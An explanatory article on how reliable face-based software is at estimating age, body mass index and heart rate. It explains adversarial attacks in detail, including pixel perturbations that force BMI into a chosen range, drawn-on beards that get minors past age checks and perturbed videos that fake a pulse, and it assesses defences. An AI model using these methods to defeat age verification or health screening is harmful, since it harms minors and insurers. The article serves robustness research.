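# Adversarial attacks on software that reads age, weight and health from faces, and what they show about its reliability

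## How software reads age, weight and health from a face

A face-based predictor is a computer model that estimates an attribute of a person, such as age, sex, body mass index or risk of death, from a photograph or video of their face. Most current predictors are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers tune on large collections of labelled pictures. Such a model can be right on average and still be easy to mislead. Its estimate can change if someone draws stubble on a child's chin or alters the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice.

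Age checks are the main use in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that age estimation now supports programmes, some of them written into law, that keep children out of social media chat rooms or stop them buying restricted goods. Medical uses are mostly still research. A review by Cheema, Boztepe and colleagues (2026), *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, covers a model that relates the age of a face to the survival of cancer patients, but it classes many such measures of ageing as research tools that are not yet fit for routine care. Manichand, Deuber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Scale*, propose estimating body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) from phone photographs, for use in video consultations and in emergencies when a drug dose depends on weight and the patient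 cannot speak. Researchers also estimate heart rate from face video by tracking the faint change in skin colour with each pulse. Life insurance is another proposed use, because age and body mass index both affect its price and a selfie costs less than a medical examination.

### From pixels to a yes or no

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, x, with three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel's red, green and blue. A predictor is a function f that turns x into an estimate f(x), such as an age of 23.4 years. To build one, engineers collect photographs of people whose age, weight or health they know, or think they know, and adjust the function's parameters until f(x) is close to the recorded value, or label, for most of the photographs. They hope the estimates will also be close for new faces.

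*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of SwinAge, software designed for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, to flag people whose face does not fit their declared date of birth. A detector first finds the face and marks the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates and scales the picture until those five points match a standard template of 112 by 112 pixels. Without this alignment, the average error rises from 2.94 to 3.77 years. A large network that other researchers had already trained to recognise faces converts the picture into a set of features, and a smaller network converts the features into an age. Only the smaller network, which has about 7 million of the 36 million weights, was trained on the 1.45 million Aadhaar photographs. This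 training took about 60 hours on two graphics cards.

The labels used to train these models may be wrong. SwinAge learned from declared dates of birth, the same records it is supposed to check, so Athar and colleagues point out that its accuracy measures agreement with the record. They reduce the problem with a training rule that gradually lowers the penalty for very large misses. By the end of training, the model is penalised barely more for a face whose record is twenty years off than for one whose record is nine years off. The labels used by Manichand and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their photographs come from a weight-loss programme whose members reported their own height and weight, although the programme did ask for a picture of the scale.

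Training doesn't specify which features the network should use, so it learns whatever correlates with the label in the training pictures. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives the example of facial hair. A beard is good evidence of adulthood in a training set, but a twelve-year-old can draw one on. A cue like this, which correlates with the attribute in the data but can change without it, is called a shortcut. More generally, these models seem to estimate how old someone looks. On one public collection labelled with both true and apparent ages, Athar and colleagues found an average error of 4.75 years against the true ages and 4.22 against the apparent ones.

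SwinAge does regression, so it outputs a number on a continuous scale. Classification instead sorts faces into separate age groups, such as 3–9, 10–19 and 20–29. A classifier usually gives a probability for each group, so its output can also be turned into a single f(x) by multiplying each group's typical age by its probability and adding the results. Wide groups make the estimate less precise, though. *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that sort people into eight or nine age groups and found an average error of 15 years, compared with 8.5 years for ten networks that estimate age directly.

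A decision also requires a decision threshold t. The decision is yes if f(x) ≥ t and no otherwise. For adult goods, t is usually 18. Sarridis and colleagues use 13, the minimum age on Instagram and Facebook. For body mass index, the usual threshold between overweight and obese is 30.

### Asking a general model instead

A vision-language model, a general-purpose network that takes pictures and text and returns text, can also answer questions about a photograph without being trained for the task. Sarridis and colleagues asked "How old does the person in this image appear to be?", required a single whole number in reply, and used that number as f(x).

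Studies disagree on whether general models estimate age better than specialised ones. Ren and colleagues compared 12 general models with 22 specialised ones on 1,100 photographs. The general models erred by 5.65 years on average and the specialised ones by 9.88. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the lowest error, at 4.32 years. Athar and colleagues found the opposite on their Aadhaar photographs, where the specialised model SwinAge had an error of 2.94 years, compared with 4.16 to 5.14 for three general models.

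The likely explanation is that Ren and colleagues used downloaded specialised models without retraining them, while SwinAge had been trained on the same kind of photograph used in its test. Small differences in procedure matter too. Both teams tested the general model Qwen3-VL on CACD, a public set of celebrity pictures, but one measured an error of 5.19 years and the other 6.71. Ren and colleagues used only 100 pictures from that set, so some of the gap may be due to chance. This fits an earlier finding by Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, that among specialised methods the choice of method made a negligible difference compared with face alignment, image resolution and the amount of data used for earlier training. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the test set is also reported.

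General-purpose models are trained on many captioned pictures of famous people. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) shows that they may recognise a person and recall an age instead of estimating one. Given a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32, the model Gemma 3 answered 50, close to his age when its training data ended. The team compared answers for recognised and random celebrity pictures with those of a specialised model, and estimated that recognition had an average effect of 1.16 years for Gemma 3 and 1.45 years for Gemini 3 Flash. Ordinary people can be affected too, if the model mistakes them for somebody famous. When the researchers shifted the internal signals of five models away from the pattern associated with recognition, average error fell by about 11%.

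### What an average error can hide

All the error figures so far are mean absolute errors. For N people with true ages y₁ to y_N, the formula is

mean absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between each person's true and predicted values, regardless of direction. It is easy to understand because it is expressed in years or in points of body mass index, but it includes no threshold for when a prediction counts as wrong.

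Mean absolute error does not show whether an error in estimated age changes a decision. Where the age limit for alcohol is 18, a shop will refuse a 17-year-old whose age the model estimates correctly. If a small change to the picture raises the estimate to 18, the shop makes the sale. An error of one year would be an excellent result for any system on the market, and in a test with a thousand faces this one would raise the mean absolute error by only a thousandth of a year. Estimating a 40-year-old's age as 52 would add twelve times as much without changing the decision.

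SwinAge's age estimates are off by 2.94 years on average, but with a plain threshold it classed 5.67% of minors as 18 or over, and 21.4% of people aged 60 or over as younger than 60. This is partly because its errors vary with age, averaging 0.75 years for children up to five and about 3.8 years around the age of 60. Its estimates also lean towards the middle of the age range, and for people over 60 they are 2.2 years too low on average. The minors in the test include toddlers, whom no model would mistake for adults, and Athar and colleagues say that the error rate close to the threshold would be higher than 5.67%. They suggest leaving a band around the threshold in which the software gives no result and a human checks the documents. With a band of 1.8 years either side of 18, the share of minors whom the software passes as adults drops to 2.15%.

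A lower average error does not guarantee better decisions. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the lowest error and read 19.2% of minors as adults. Seed-1.6 had a larger error, 5.45 years, but read only 16.3% of minors as adults. That gap is too small to mean much, since the percentages are consistent with a pool of 104 minors, which would make it about three faces. FaceXFormer is a clearer example. Its average error was 14 years, yet it read just 1.9% of minors as adults, but it also read half of all adults as minors.

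Manichand and colleagues report that software estimating body mass index had a mean absolute error of 3.66 points from the face alone and 2.56 points from the whole body. The overweight range, from 25 to 30, is only five points wide. The researchers warn that even the smaller error could get an overweight patient labelled obese, which can trigger treatment.

### Changes that leave the person as they were

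The errors described so far were accidental. Let T be a change to the picture, or to the face before the camera takes it, that does not alter the true attribute, such as drawing a moustache on a child, and let T(x) be the altered picture. Sarridis and colleagues require a robust age check to give the same decision for x and T(x). The estimate may change a little, provided it stays on the same side of t. An adversarial change is a T that somebody has chosen in order to move the prediction.

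Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that estimated every person's age as 30 would be perfectly consistent. SSR-Net, one of the models compared by Ren and colleagues, came close to this for the purposes of an age check. It classified every minor as an adult, so no attack was needed to get a minor past the check.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, but may be able to submit pictures and see the results, or may develop an attack on a different model in the hope that it also works on this one. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but NIST explains that testing white-box attacks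 shows how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker.

Attacks also differ in where the change happens. Digital attacks alter the image file, usually by adding a perturbation, which is a small change to each pixel value. Researchers have used them to make software estimate the wrong body mass index from a photograph. The attacker must get the altered file into the system, which is simple with an upload and harder with a live camera. Physical attacks alter what the camera captures. Sarridis and colleagues cite earlier work that fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and with a pattern on a hat. A physical change has to work despite variations in lighting and movement, but it needs no access to the software, so a teenager using a make-up pencil can keep trying until one attempt works.

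### Accuracy, stability and resistance

People often use "reliability" to mean three different things. Accuracy is how close the estimates are to the true values on ordinary pictures. Stability is whether the estimates stay about the same under ordinary variation, such as poor light, blur or file compression. Resistance is whether they stay about the same when someone alters the picture to mislead the software.

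Imgrund and colleagues tested stability by adding noise, blur, compression and artificial snow or fog to photographs and measuring how much the age estimates changed. Most of the general models appeared very stable on celebrities they recognised, but much less stable on other people. Heavy noise did not change the estimate of 50 for Will Smith, but it changed the estimate for an unknown person by 35 years. An estimate based on a memorised age depends little on the pixels, so a benchmark with many famous faces can make a model seem more stable than it is.

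Stability is also weak evidence of resistance to attack. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step on the 0–255 scale moves the estimated age by a ten-thousandth of a year. Random noise of one step raises the estimate about as often as it lowers it, so most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about a week. A white-box attacker can compute which direction raises the estimate for each value and move all of them that way at once, which adds nearly 3.8 years with a change of the same size. Real networks are messier, but the gap between the effects of random and deliberate changes arises in the same way.

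Imgrund and colleagues report that changes smaller than one step in a pixel's colour value reliably shifted the estimates of the models they studied. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so the smallest of these changes would be lost on saving, and someone trying to fool the software with an uploaded file would need slightly larger ones. SwinAge is meant to catch people who lie about their age, but Athar and colleagues state that they did not design it to withstand a manipulated appearance.

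## Forcing a wrong body mass index from a photograph

Body mass index is a good test case for attacks because its thresholds are well known (25 for overweight, 30 for obese) and a wrong estimate could affect what someone pays for life insurance. In *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index*, Levin, Meng and colleagues (2019) altered face photographs by a few steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, which was enough to change a neural network's estimates from obese to normal weight, or the reverse. They took the task and most of their test photographs from Face-to-BMI, an earlier predictor whose estimates were rough even without an attack.

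### How much a face reveals about weight

Kocabey, Camurcu and colleagues (2017) collected the pictures for *Face-to-BMI* from a Reddit forum where people post photographs of themselves before and after a change in weight. They cropped the faces by hand and ended up with 4,206, each with a height and a weight. More than half of the faces (2,368) show people with a body mass index above 30, and only 687 show people below the overweight range. A network that other researchers had trained to recognise faces converted each picture into features, and support vector regression, a simpler statistical method, estimated body mass index from them. For the main test, the team trained on 3,368 faces and tested on 838, with no person in both sets.

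On the test faces, the correlation between estimated and recorded values was 0.65 (0.71 for men and 0.57 for women), which means that the estimates account for about 42% of the variation between people. When the team included the other picture of every test person in the training set, the correlation rose to 0.68. A correlation doesn't show how many points a typical estimate is off. Yousaf, Hussein and Sultani (2021), in *Estimation of BMI from Facial Images using Semantic Segmentation based Region-Aware Pooling*, reran the published code and found that its estimates were off by 5.16 points on average. Their own model, which summarises the eyes, nose, neck and other regions separately, was still off by 4.99 points, about the width of the whole overweight range.

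People do about as badly as the software. Kocabey and colleagues showed online workers 900 pairs of faces and asked which person was more overweight. The workers' accuracy was within two percentage points of the software's overall, and they did slightly better than it when the two people were close in weight. The researchers call their tool "noisy at the individual level" and recommend it for comparing the averages of groups.

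The errors also differ between groups. Kocabey and colleagues paired men with women of nearly the same body mass index, so an unbiased tool would rate each sex as heavier half the time. The actual tool rated the woman as heavier in 1,037 of 2,000 pairs, which is borderline evidence of bias. In 2,000 pairs of one white and one Black person, it rated the white person as heavier 1,085 times, a clearer imbalance, but some of those faces came from the training set.

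*An Examination of Bias of Facial Analysis based BMI Prediction Models* (Siddiqui, Rattani and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test of five standard networks on 3,996 photographs, balanced by sex, race and weight class. The mean absolute error was 3.53 points for Black men, 3.74 for white men, 3.77 for Black women and 4.44 for white women. The errors probably differ because weight shows more in some faces than in others. Obese Black men had faces about 20% wider relative to their height than other Black men, while the difference for white women was only 6%. When people were sorted into normal, overweight and obese, the networks classified only 31% of overweight Black women correctly, no better than guessing.

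### Searching for a small change that works

Levin and colleagues trained their own network instead of attacking Face-to-BMI directly. They started from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjusted all the weights on 7,000 of 9,045 photographs from federal and state prisons, and kept the other 2,045 and all 4,206 of the Reddit faces for testing.

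Their attacker knows the network's weights and can edit any pixel, including the background. The goal is to bring the estimate into a chosen range from L to U. If x is the photograph, f the predictor and δ the perturbation, the ideal attack would solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to L ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ U, with every value of x + δ a whole number from 0 to 255

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the perturbation, such as the largest change to any pixel value. The whole-number condition makes the problem very hard to solve exactly, because the picture has more than 150,000 values and there is no smooth path from one whole number to the next. Levin and colleagues therefore drop that condition during the search and aim for the middle of the range:

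minimise (f(x + δ) − (L + U)/2)² subject to every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 255

For the normal-weight target, L is 18.7 and U is 24.9, so the search aims at 21.8. Any estimate within 3.1 points of that value is inside the range.

The search method is projected gradient descent, starting from the unaltered photograph (δ = 0). At each step the attacker computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the squared distance changes with each pixel value, and moves every value slightly in the direction that reduces the distance. Engineers use the same calculation to train a network, except that here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The attacker then resets any value outside the 0–255 scale to the nearest end of it, which is the "projection", rounds δ to whole numbers and checks the estimate for the rounded picture. The search stops as soon as that estimate falls between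 L and U.

The relaxed problem does not penalise large perturbations. They stay small only because the search starts from zero and stops early, so a more careful attacker could probably find smaller ones.

The published pseudocode contains an error that could mislead anyone repeating the attack. Its loop runs while the step count is below the maximum "or" the estimate is outside the target range, but the "or" should be "and". As printed, the search would use all its steps even after reaching the range, and would never end if it couldn't reach it. The error is probably only in the printed version, because most of the plotted estimates sit at the near edge of the target range, where a search that stops on reaching the range would leave them.

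### How small the changes were

Levin and colleagues ran the attack with two target ranges for body mass index, 18.7 to 24.9 to make people look healthy and 30 to 40 to make them look obese. They print eight Reddit photographs whose estimates they forced into the normal range without changing any pixel value by more than 2. Across the prison test photographs, the largest change was roughly 5 out of 255. Both changes are too small for most people to notice. The perturbations were larger when the original estimate was further from the target range. Rounding occasionally moved an estimate to the far side of the range.

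A calculation that is not in the paper helps to explain why such small changes are enough. A colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 input values. Suppose the network estimates a body mass index of 33 and the attacker wants 24.9, a drop of 8.1 points, while changing each value by at most 2 grey levels. The changes can total 309,174 levels, so each level only needs to lower the estimate by about 0.000026 points on average. At that rate, changing a single value by 100 levels would shift the estimate by less than 0.003 points, so an ordinary inspection would not identify the network as oversensitive.

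If the network behaves roughly like a linear function over such short distances, the largest shift an attacker can achieve is

largest shift = ε × Σ |wᵢ|

where ε is the largest change allowed to any value and wᵢ is the slope of the estimate with respect to input i. A target twice as far away needs an ε twice as large, which fits the growth that Levin and colleagues observed. Random changes of 2 levels, by contrast, would typically move the estimate by only about 0.02 points, because their effects mostly cancel.

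Levin and colleagues plot their results but give no table of success rates, so it is unclear how often the search failed. They also don't report the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, which matters because they measure each attack from the network's original estimate and not from the person's true body mass index. If the network wrongly estimated a slim person's index at 31, the "make healthy" attack would have corrected the mistake. They also altered the picture at the exact size the network takes in. A real attacker would have to upload a file that the insurer's software then crops, resizes and perhaps compresses, and any of these steps could disturb the perturbation.

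The attack also needs the network's weights. *Attacks against Neural Networks* (Matak, 2019), a thesis on age estimation, covers attackers who see only the label the network assigns to each picture they submit. Matak relaxed the target for them, counting any age outside a chosen group as a success, because a minor whom the software takes for 55 gets past an age check as easily as one it takes for 65. The range from L to U gives the body mass index attack similar freedom.

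Levin and colleagues present their work as extending adversarial attacks from classification to regression. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) had already published a general method for attacking both, so the work is novel more for applying these attacks to faces and insurance. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* uses the network's Jacobian, the table of each output's slope with respect to each input, to derive a different white-box attack. Its abstract describes attacks on regression as understudied.

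Nobody seems to have published an attack on a newer body mass index model, so there is no direct evidence on whether current ones are harder to fool, and there is little reason to expect that they are. The phone software of Manichand and colleagues filters out unsuitable pictures, but it only checks that the person is large enough in the frame and standing normally, and a perturbation of two grey levels would change neither. The model also runs on the phone, which is good for privacy but puts the model's weights on a device that the attacker may own.

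### Whether anyone would edit the pixels

One objection is that real insurance applicants don't compute gradients, and it is also doubtful whether insurers estimate anyone's weight from a photograph. Lapetus made the best-known attempt to sell them the idea. Karl Ricanek, one of the researchers behind the bias study by Siddiqui and colleagues, founded the company with the public health professor S. Jay Olshansky. The US broadcaster KQED reported that Lapetus launched its first selfie tool, Chronos, in November 2015, and that several of the largest life insurers declined to comment on it. Fox Business' *How Your Selfie Could Affect Your Life Insurance* describes how the tool would work if an insurer adopted it, which would first require state regulators' approval.

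Lapetus kept promoting the idea. Its slides for a 2018 underwriting seminar, published by the Society of Actuaries (2018), list "BMI Detection" among the things a computer can do with a face. In 2020 the trade site Biometric Update reported that Lapetus planned to release a product called Janus in 2021 and claimed it could accurately detect sex, age and body mass index from a "medical selfie" in under two minutes. The software company SAS (2023) called the use of selfies for this purpose a serious risk for insurers. None of this shows that an insurer has ever priced a policy from a face, and there seems to be no public evidence of it from 2024 to 2026, so for now the insurance attack is a warning about a proposed use.

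If insurers adopted such software, applicants would have a motive to fool it. *The Added Value of Medical Testing in Underwriting Life Insurance* found that body mass index and the applicant's health declaration were the main variables distinguishing people with a possible extra mortality of at least 25% from those without. But an applicant who wants to seem thinner can already understate their weight on the form, and the same study notes that heavier people may do so.

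In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make a broader version of this objection. They argue that most research on defences assumes an attacker who receives a random picture and may only change it imperceptibly, although few real attackers work under those rules. They take an easier route to the attacker's goal as a sign that researchers have missed something about the system's security. They ask researchers to specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes are possible. The attacker might be limited to imperceptible changes, to edits that preserve the content or to inputs that wouldn't arouse suspicion, or might face no limits at all. One of their examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to evade automatic detection, a change that viewers can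 see but don't mind.

By these standards, Levin and colleagues' attacker is unrealistic. An applicant probably wouldn't have the model's weights, but would have more freedom, because the applicant takes the photograph and the edit doesn't need to be invisible if no person ever looks at it. According to KQED, Chronos compares the selfie with the photograph on the applicant's driving licence, so the picture must still pass as the same person. Even so, the applicant could choose a flattering angle, take fifty selfies and send the best, or slim the jaw with a photo editor, all without any mathematics.

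Levin and colleagues' other scenario, in which someone makes a rival look obese to sabotage the rival's application, is less plausible. The saboteur would need to alter the file between the applicant's phone and the insurer's network, and anyone with that access could probably do more serious harm.

Levin and colleagues accept part of the objection. They call a physical attack more realistic and suggest restricting the changes to skin as a step towards make-up that lowers the estimate. They didn't try either. They advise insurers to be cautious with body mass index predicted from images.

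### What invisible changes imply about ordinary photographs

A two-level change in pixel values can move an estimate by several points, which may also reveal something about how the network handles unedited photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that it does in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their view, networks learn patterns that predict the answer but that people can't see or wouldn't think to use, and attackers exploit those patterns.

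Their definitions are for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature φ is a function that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry something looks. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y · φ(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

average of [lowest value of y · φ(x + δ) over the allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

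A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so networks learn both kinds.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, the researchers chose a random target class and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class. They then relabelled the picture to match, so a photograph of a dog might carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, the new labels followed a fixed rule, so the visible content of each class was consistently paired with the same wrong label. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly. Since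 it had no other source for learning the correct classes, the perturbations must have contained information about the target classes that also holds for real photographs.

Skin colour is a plausible source of such information about body mass index. Mayer, Windhager and colleagues (2017), in *BMI and WHR Are Reflected in Female Facial Shape and Texture*, photographed young women and found that those with a higher index had brighter, redder skin and rounder faces. Wolffhechel, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Utility of a Data-Driven Approach for Assessing BMI*, found that colour alone predicted body mass index better than the facial proportions measured in earlier studies. A much larger Japanese study of almost 388,000 accounts in a screening programme, *Associations of Multidimensional Image-Derived Facial Skin Scores with Adiposity Measures* (2026), found that commercial facial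 skin scores added a modest amount of information about body mass index beyond age, sex and redness.

A change of two grey levels could imitate a faint reddening across a whole face. Nobody has checked whether the AlexNet predictor used such reddening as a signal. If it did, its estimates would also depend on the lighting and on how each phone processes colour, and they could go wrong on a new phone even without an attacker.

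Other researchers have disputed parts of this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than patterns with no visible meaning. In a face, the equivalent might be a short stretch of the jawline. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

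*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that exploit predictive patterns from attacks that exploit accidents of one particular set of weights, which it calls adversarial bugs. Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and check whether the altered picture changes the copies' predictions too. If it does, the perturbation has altered something that networks generally learn from the data. If only the original network's prediction changes, the perturbation has probably exploited a flaw in that network.

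In the researchers' tests, a sizeable share of the weakest attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used predictive patterns. Bugs were also fragile. The researchers built perturbations designed not to carry over to other copies of the model, then slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the pictures. About 86% of these pictures went back to their correct class, whereas ordinary adversarial pictures kept the false class about 95% of the time.

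Levin and colleagues attacked a single network, so their result doesn't show whether the perturbations were bugs or exploited predictive patterns. If they were bugs, averaging several networks might remove much of the problem, and the attack would be weak evidence about ordinary photographs. If they exploited predictive patterns, retraining wouldn't help and the worry about new phones would be justified. Training four more copies of the AlexNet predictor and testing them on the same altered faces would be an easy way to find out.

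Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reach a conclusion about reliability without asking what the features are. They start from a linear model and a picture to which they add random noise with standard deviation σ at every input. If a share μ of the noisy copies (less than half) end up on the wrong side of the decision threshold, then the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

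d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In their example σ is 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 1% of the noisy copies produce an error. The nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far.

The gap widens as pictures get larger. For the AlexNet predictor, whose input has 154,587 values, the same 1% error rate would put the nearest error about 170 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is. Real networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to the predicted relationship. They conclude that nearby adversarial pictures should be expected, given how often the same networks fail on pictures with random noise added.

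An evaluator can easily add noise to a few thousand copies of a photograph and count how often the estimated body mass index crosses 30. If it does so even occasionally, a much smaller deliberate change will almost certainly have the same effect. Finding no crossings is less conclusive, because small changes to the photograph may still cause errors.

Ford and colleagues also found a failure that involved no attacker. One of their networks classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly when they added the noise directly in the computer's memory. On a published version of the same test, stored as compressed JPEG files, it classified only 10% correctly, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Phones and websites compress photographs all the time, so compression may be a more pressing problem for a face-based predictor than the attack by Levin and colleagues.

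### Making the estimate harder to move

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence. Instead of learning from the original photographs, the network learns from the worst perturbed version of each one. For a predictor that outputs a number, the training problem becomes

minimise the average of [largest value of (f(x + δ) − y)² over the allowed δ]

where y is the recorded body mass index and the minimisation is over the network's weights. For a linear predictor whose inputs may each change by at most ε, the inner part has an exact solution:

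largest squared error = (|f(x) − y| + ε × Σ |wᵢ|)²

Training therefore has to reduce both the ordinary error and the sum of the slopes. In the earlier example, a change of 2 grey levels moved the estimate by 8.1 points, so the slopes add up to about 4 points per level. Training would have to cut that sum to an eighth of its value to limit the worst shift to one point.

If faint differences in skin colour really do help to predict weight, a network with flatter slopes, which ignores them, will do worse on unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues show that making a network robust can reduce its accuracy in this way, although they also describe cases where a network could be both robust and accurate. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024), which deals with recordings of brain activity, cites earlier work in which conventional robust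 training usually noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered data. There seem to be no published figures for body mass index, where the error is already large enough to put people in the wrong weight class. Robust training also takes much longer, roughly ten times as long if the search for each perturbation takes ten steps.

The protection has limits too. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks resisted bugs very well until the perturbation was large enough to alter predictive patterns. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against noise and blur but lowered accuracy on some other distortions. On pictures with severely altered contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time and the ordinary one 86%. An insurer could end up with a predictor that withstands an attack nobody makes but is less accurate on badly lit selfies.

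Simpler remedies have a poor record. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective, including compressing each picture before the network processes it. None improved performance on pictures with random noise either, so a noise test would have shown early that they did not work.

Certified smoothing puts a mathematical limit on how far a perturbation can move an estimate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described a widely used version for classifiers in 2019, and the idea also works for regression. The software makes many copies of the photograph, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and reports the median of the estimates. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and measure the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. For any perturbation of size ε or less, the new median must lie between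 the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original noisy estimates, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 84th percentile is a body mass index below 30, no perturbation of that size can make the software call the person obese. Because the software estimates the percentiles from a finite number of copies, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

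For photographs of this size, though, the guarantee covers very little. A change of 2 levels to all 154,587 values has a size of 786 on this measure. For σ to match that, the noise would need a standard deviation three times the entire pixel scale, which would obliterate the face. Noise with a standard deviation of 64, a quarter of the scale, already makes a picture very grainy. At that noise level, with ε equal to σ, the guarantee would cover a change of one level to about 4,100 of the values, fewer than 3% of them.

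The network must also work well in heavy noise, which is hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 38 grey levels. It classified 77.5% of equally noisy test pictures correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on clean ones. Each estimate also requires hundreds or thousands of runs of the network instead of one. Smaller pictures would make the guarantee less weak, because an attacker would have fewer values to change, but they would contain less of the detail that the estimate depends on.

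## Forcing a wrong heart rate from a face video

Heart rate, unlike weight, is almost invisible in a person's face. Software that measures a pulse from video relies on colour changes too faint for people to notice, so an attacker only has to add another faint change that is slightly stronger. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) did this by editing video files and then by shining a coloured light on people's faces. Their results also matter without an attacker, because lamps, screens and passing traffic change the light on a face too.

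### How a camera measures a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels under the skin. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs light, so the face reflects slightly less light when those vessels are full. Recovering a pulse from these changes is called remote photoplethysmography. The change in a single pixel may be smaller than one grey level, but averaging over thousands of pixels reveals it. Camera noise pushes some pixels up a level and others down, and a few more go down when the skin darkens, which lowers the average.

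Two widely used methods, CHROM and POS, average the red, green and blue values over the skin in each frame, then combine the three averages with formulas designed to cancel out movement and changes in overall brightness. Speth and colleagues mainly attacked RPNet, a neural network that processes 135 frames (1.5 seconds) at a time. Other software first crops the face and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. RPNet then outputs one number per frame, which together form a waveform that should rise and fall with the pulse.

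To get a heart rate, the software takes 30 seconds of the waveform and uses a Fourier transform to measure how strong each frequency in it is. The strongest frequency, in cycles per second, gives the result:

heart rate in beats per minute = 60 × strongest frequency

A peak at 1.2 cycles per second corresponds to a heart rate of 72 beats per minute. On 11 test subjects from DDPM, a public collection of face videos, RPNet's estimates differed from a finger sensor's readings by an average of 2.09 beats per minute.

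Choosing the strongest frequency makes the method easy to hijack. Suppose the recovered signal is the sum of a real pulse with strength a and frequency f₀ and a false one with strength b and frequency f₁:

signal(t) = a × sin(2πf₀t) + b × sin(2πf₁t)

As b rises above a, the reported heart rate jumps from the true rate to the false one, however far apart the two rates are. A small increase in interference can therefore turn an accurate reading into a very wrong one.

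### Replacing the pulse in the file

In the digital attack, the attacker has the video and knows RPNet's weights. Speth and colleagues chose 12 target rates, from 20 to 240 beats per minute in steps of 20, and drew a smooth wave at each rate for the network to reproduce. They used the same kind of gradient search as the attack on body mass index, but the aim was to match a whole waveform instead of a single number. With J as the mismatch between RPNet's output and the target wave, each step of the search updates a running direction g and then the perturbation δ:

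g ← 0.9 × g + (gradient of J, scaled to a fixed total size)

δ ← δ − (1/50) × sign(g)

The factor 0.9 keeps most of the previous direction, which helps the search get past places where it would get stuck using the gradient alone. After 50 steps, no pixel value has changed by more than one grey level.

An attack counts as successful at a given moment if the estimate is closer to the target than to the truth. With y as the true rate, ŷ as the estimate and ỹ as the target, the condition is

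|ŷ − ỹ| < |ŷ − y|

This definition of success is generous. If the true rate is 70 beats per minute and the target is 240, an estimate of 160 counts as a success although it is 80 beats short of the target. The definition hardly matters for the basic digital attack, because it succeeded 99.9% of the time and the average distance from the target was 0.00 beats per minute.

The average error against the true heart rate was 67.8 beats per minute. Because the estimates landed almost exactly on the targets, this error is essentially the average gap between the targets and the subjects' real heart rates. It would change with different targets, so we can learn little about RPNet from it.

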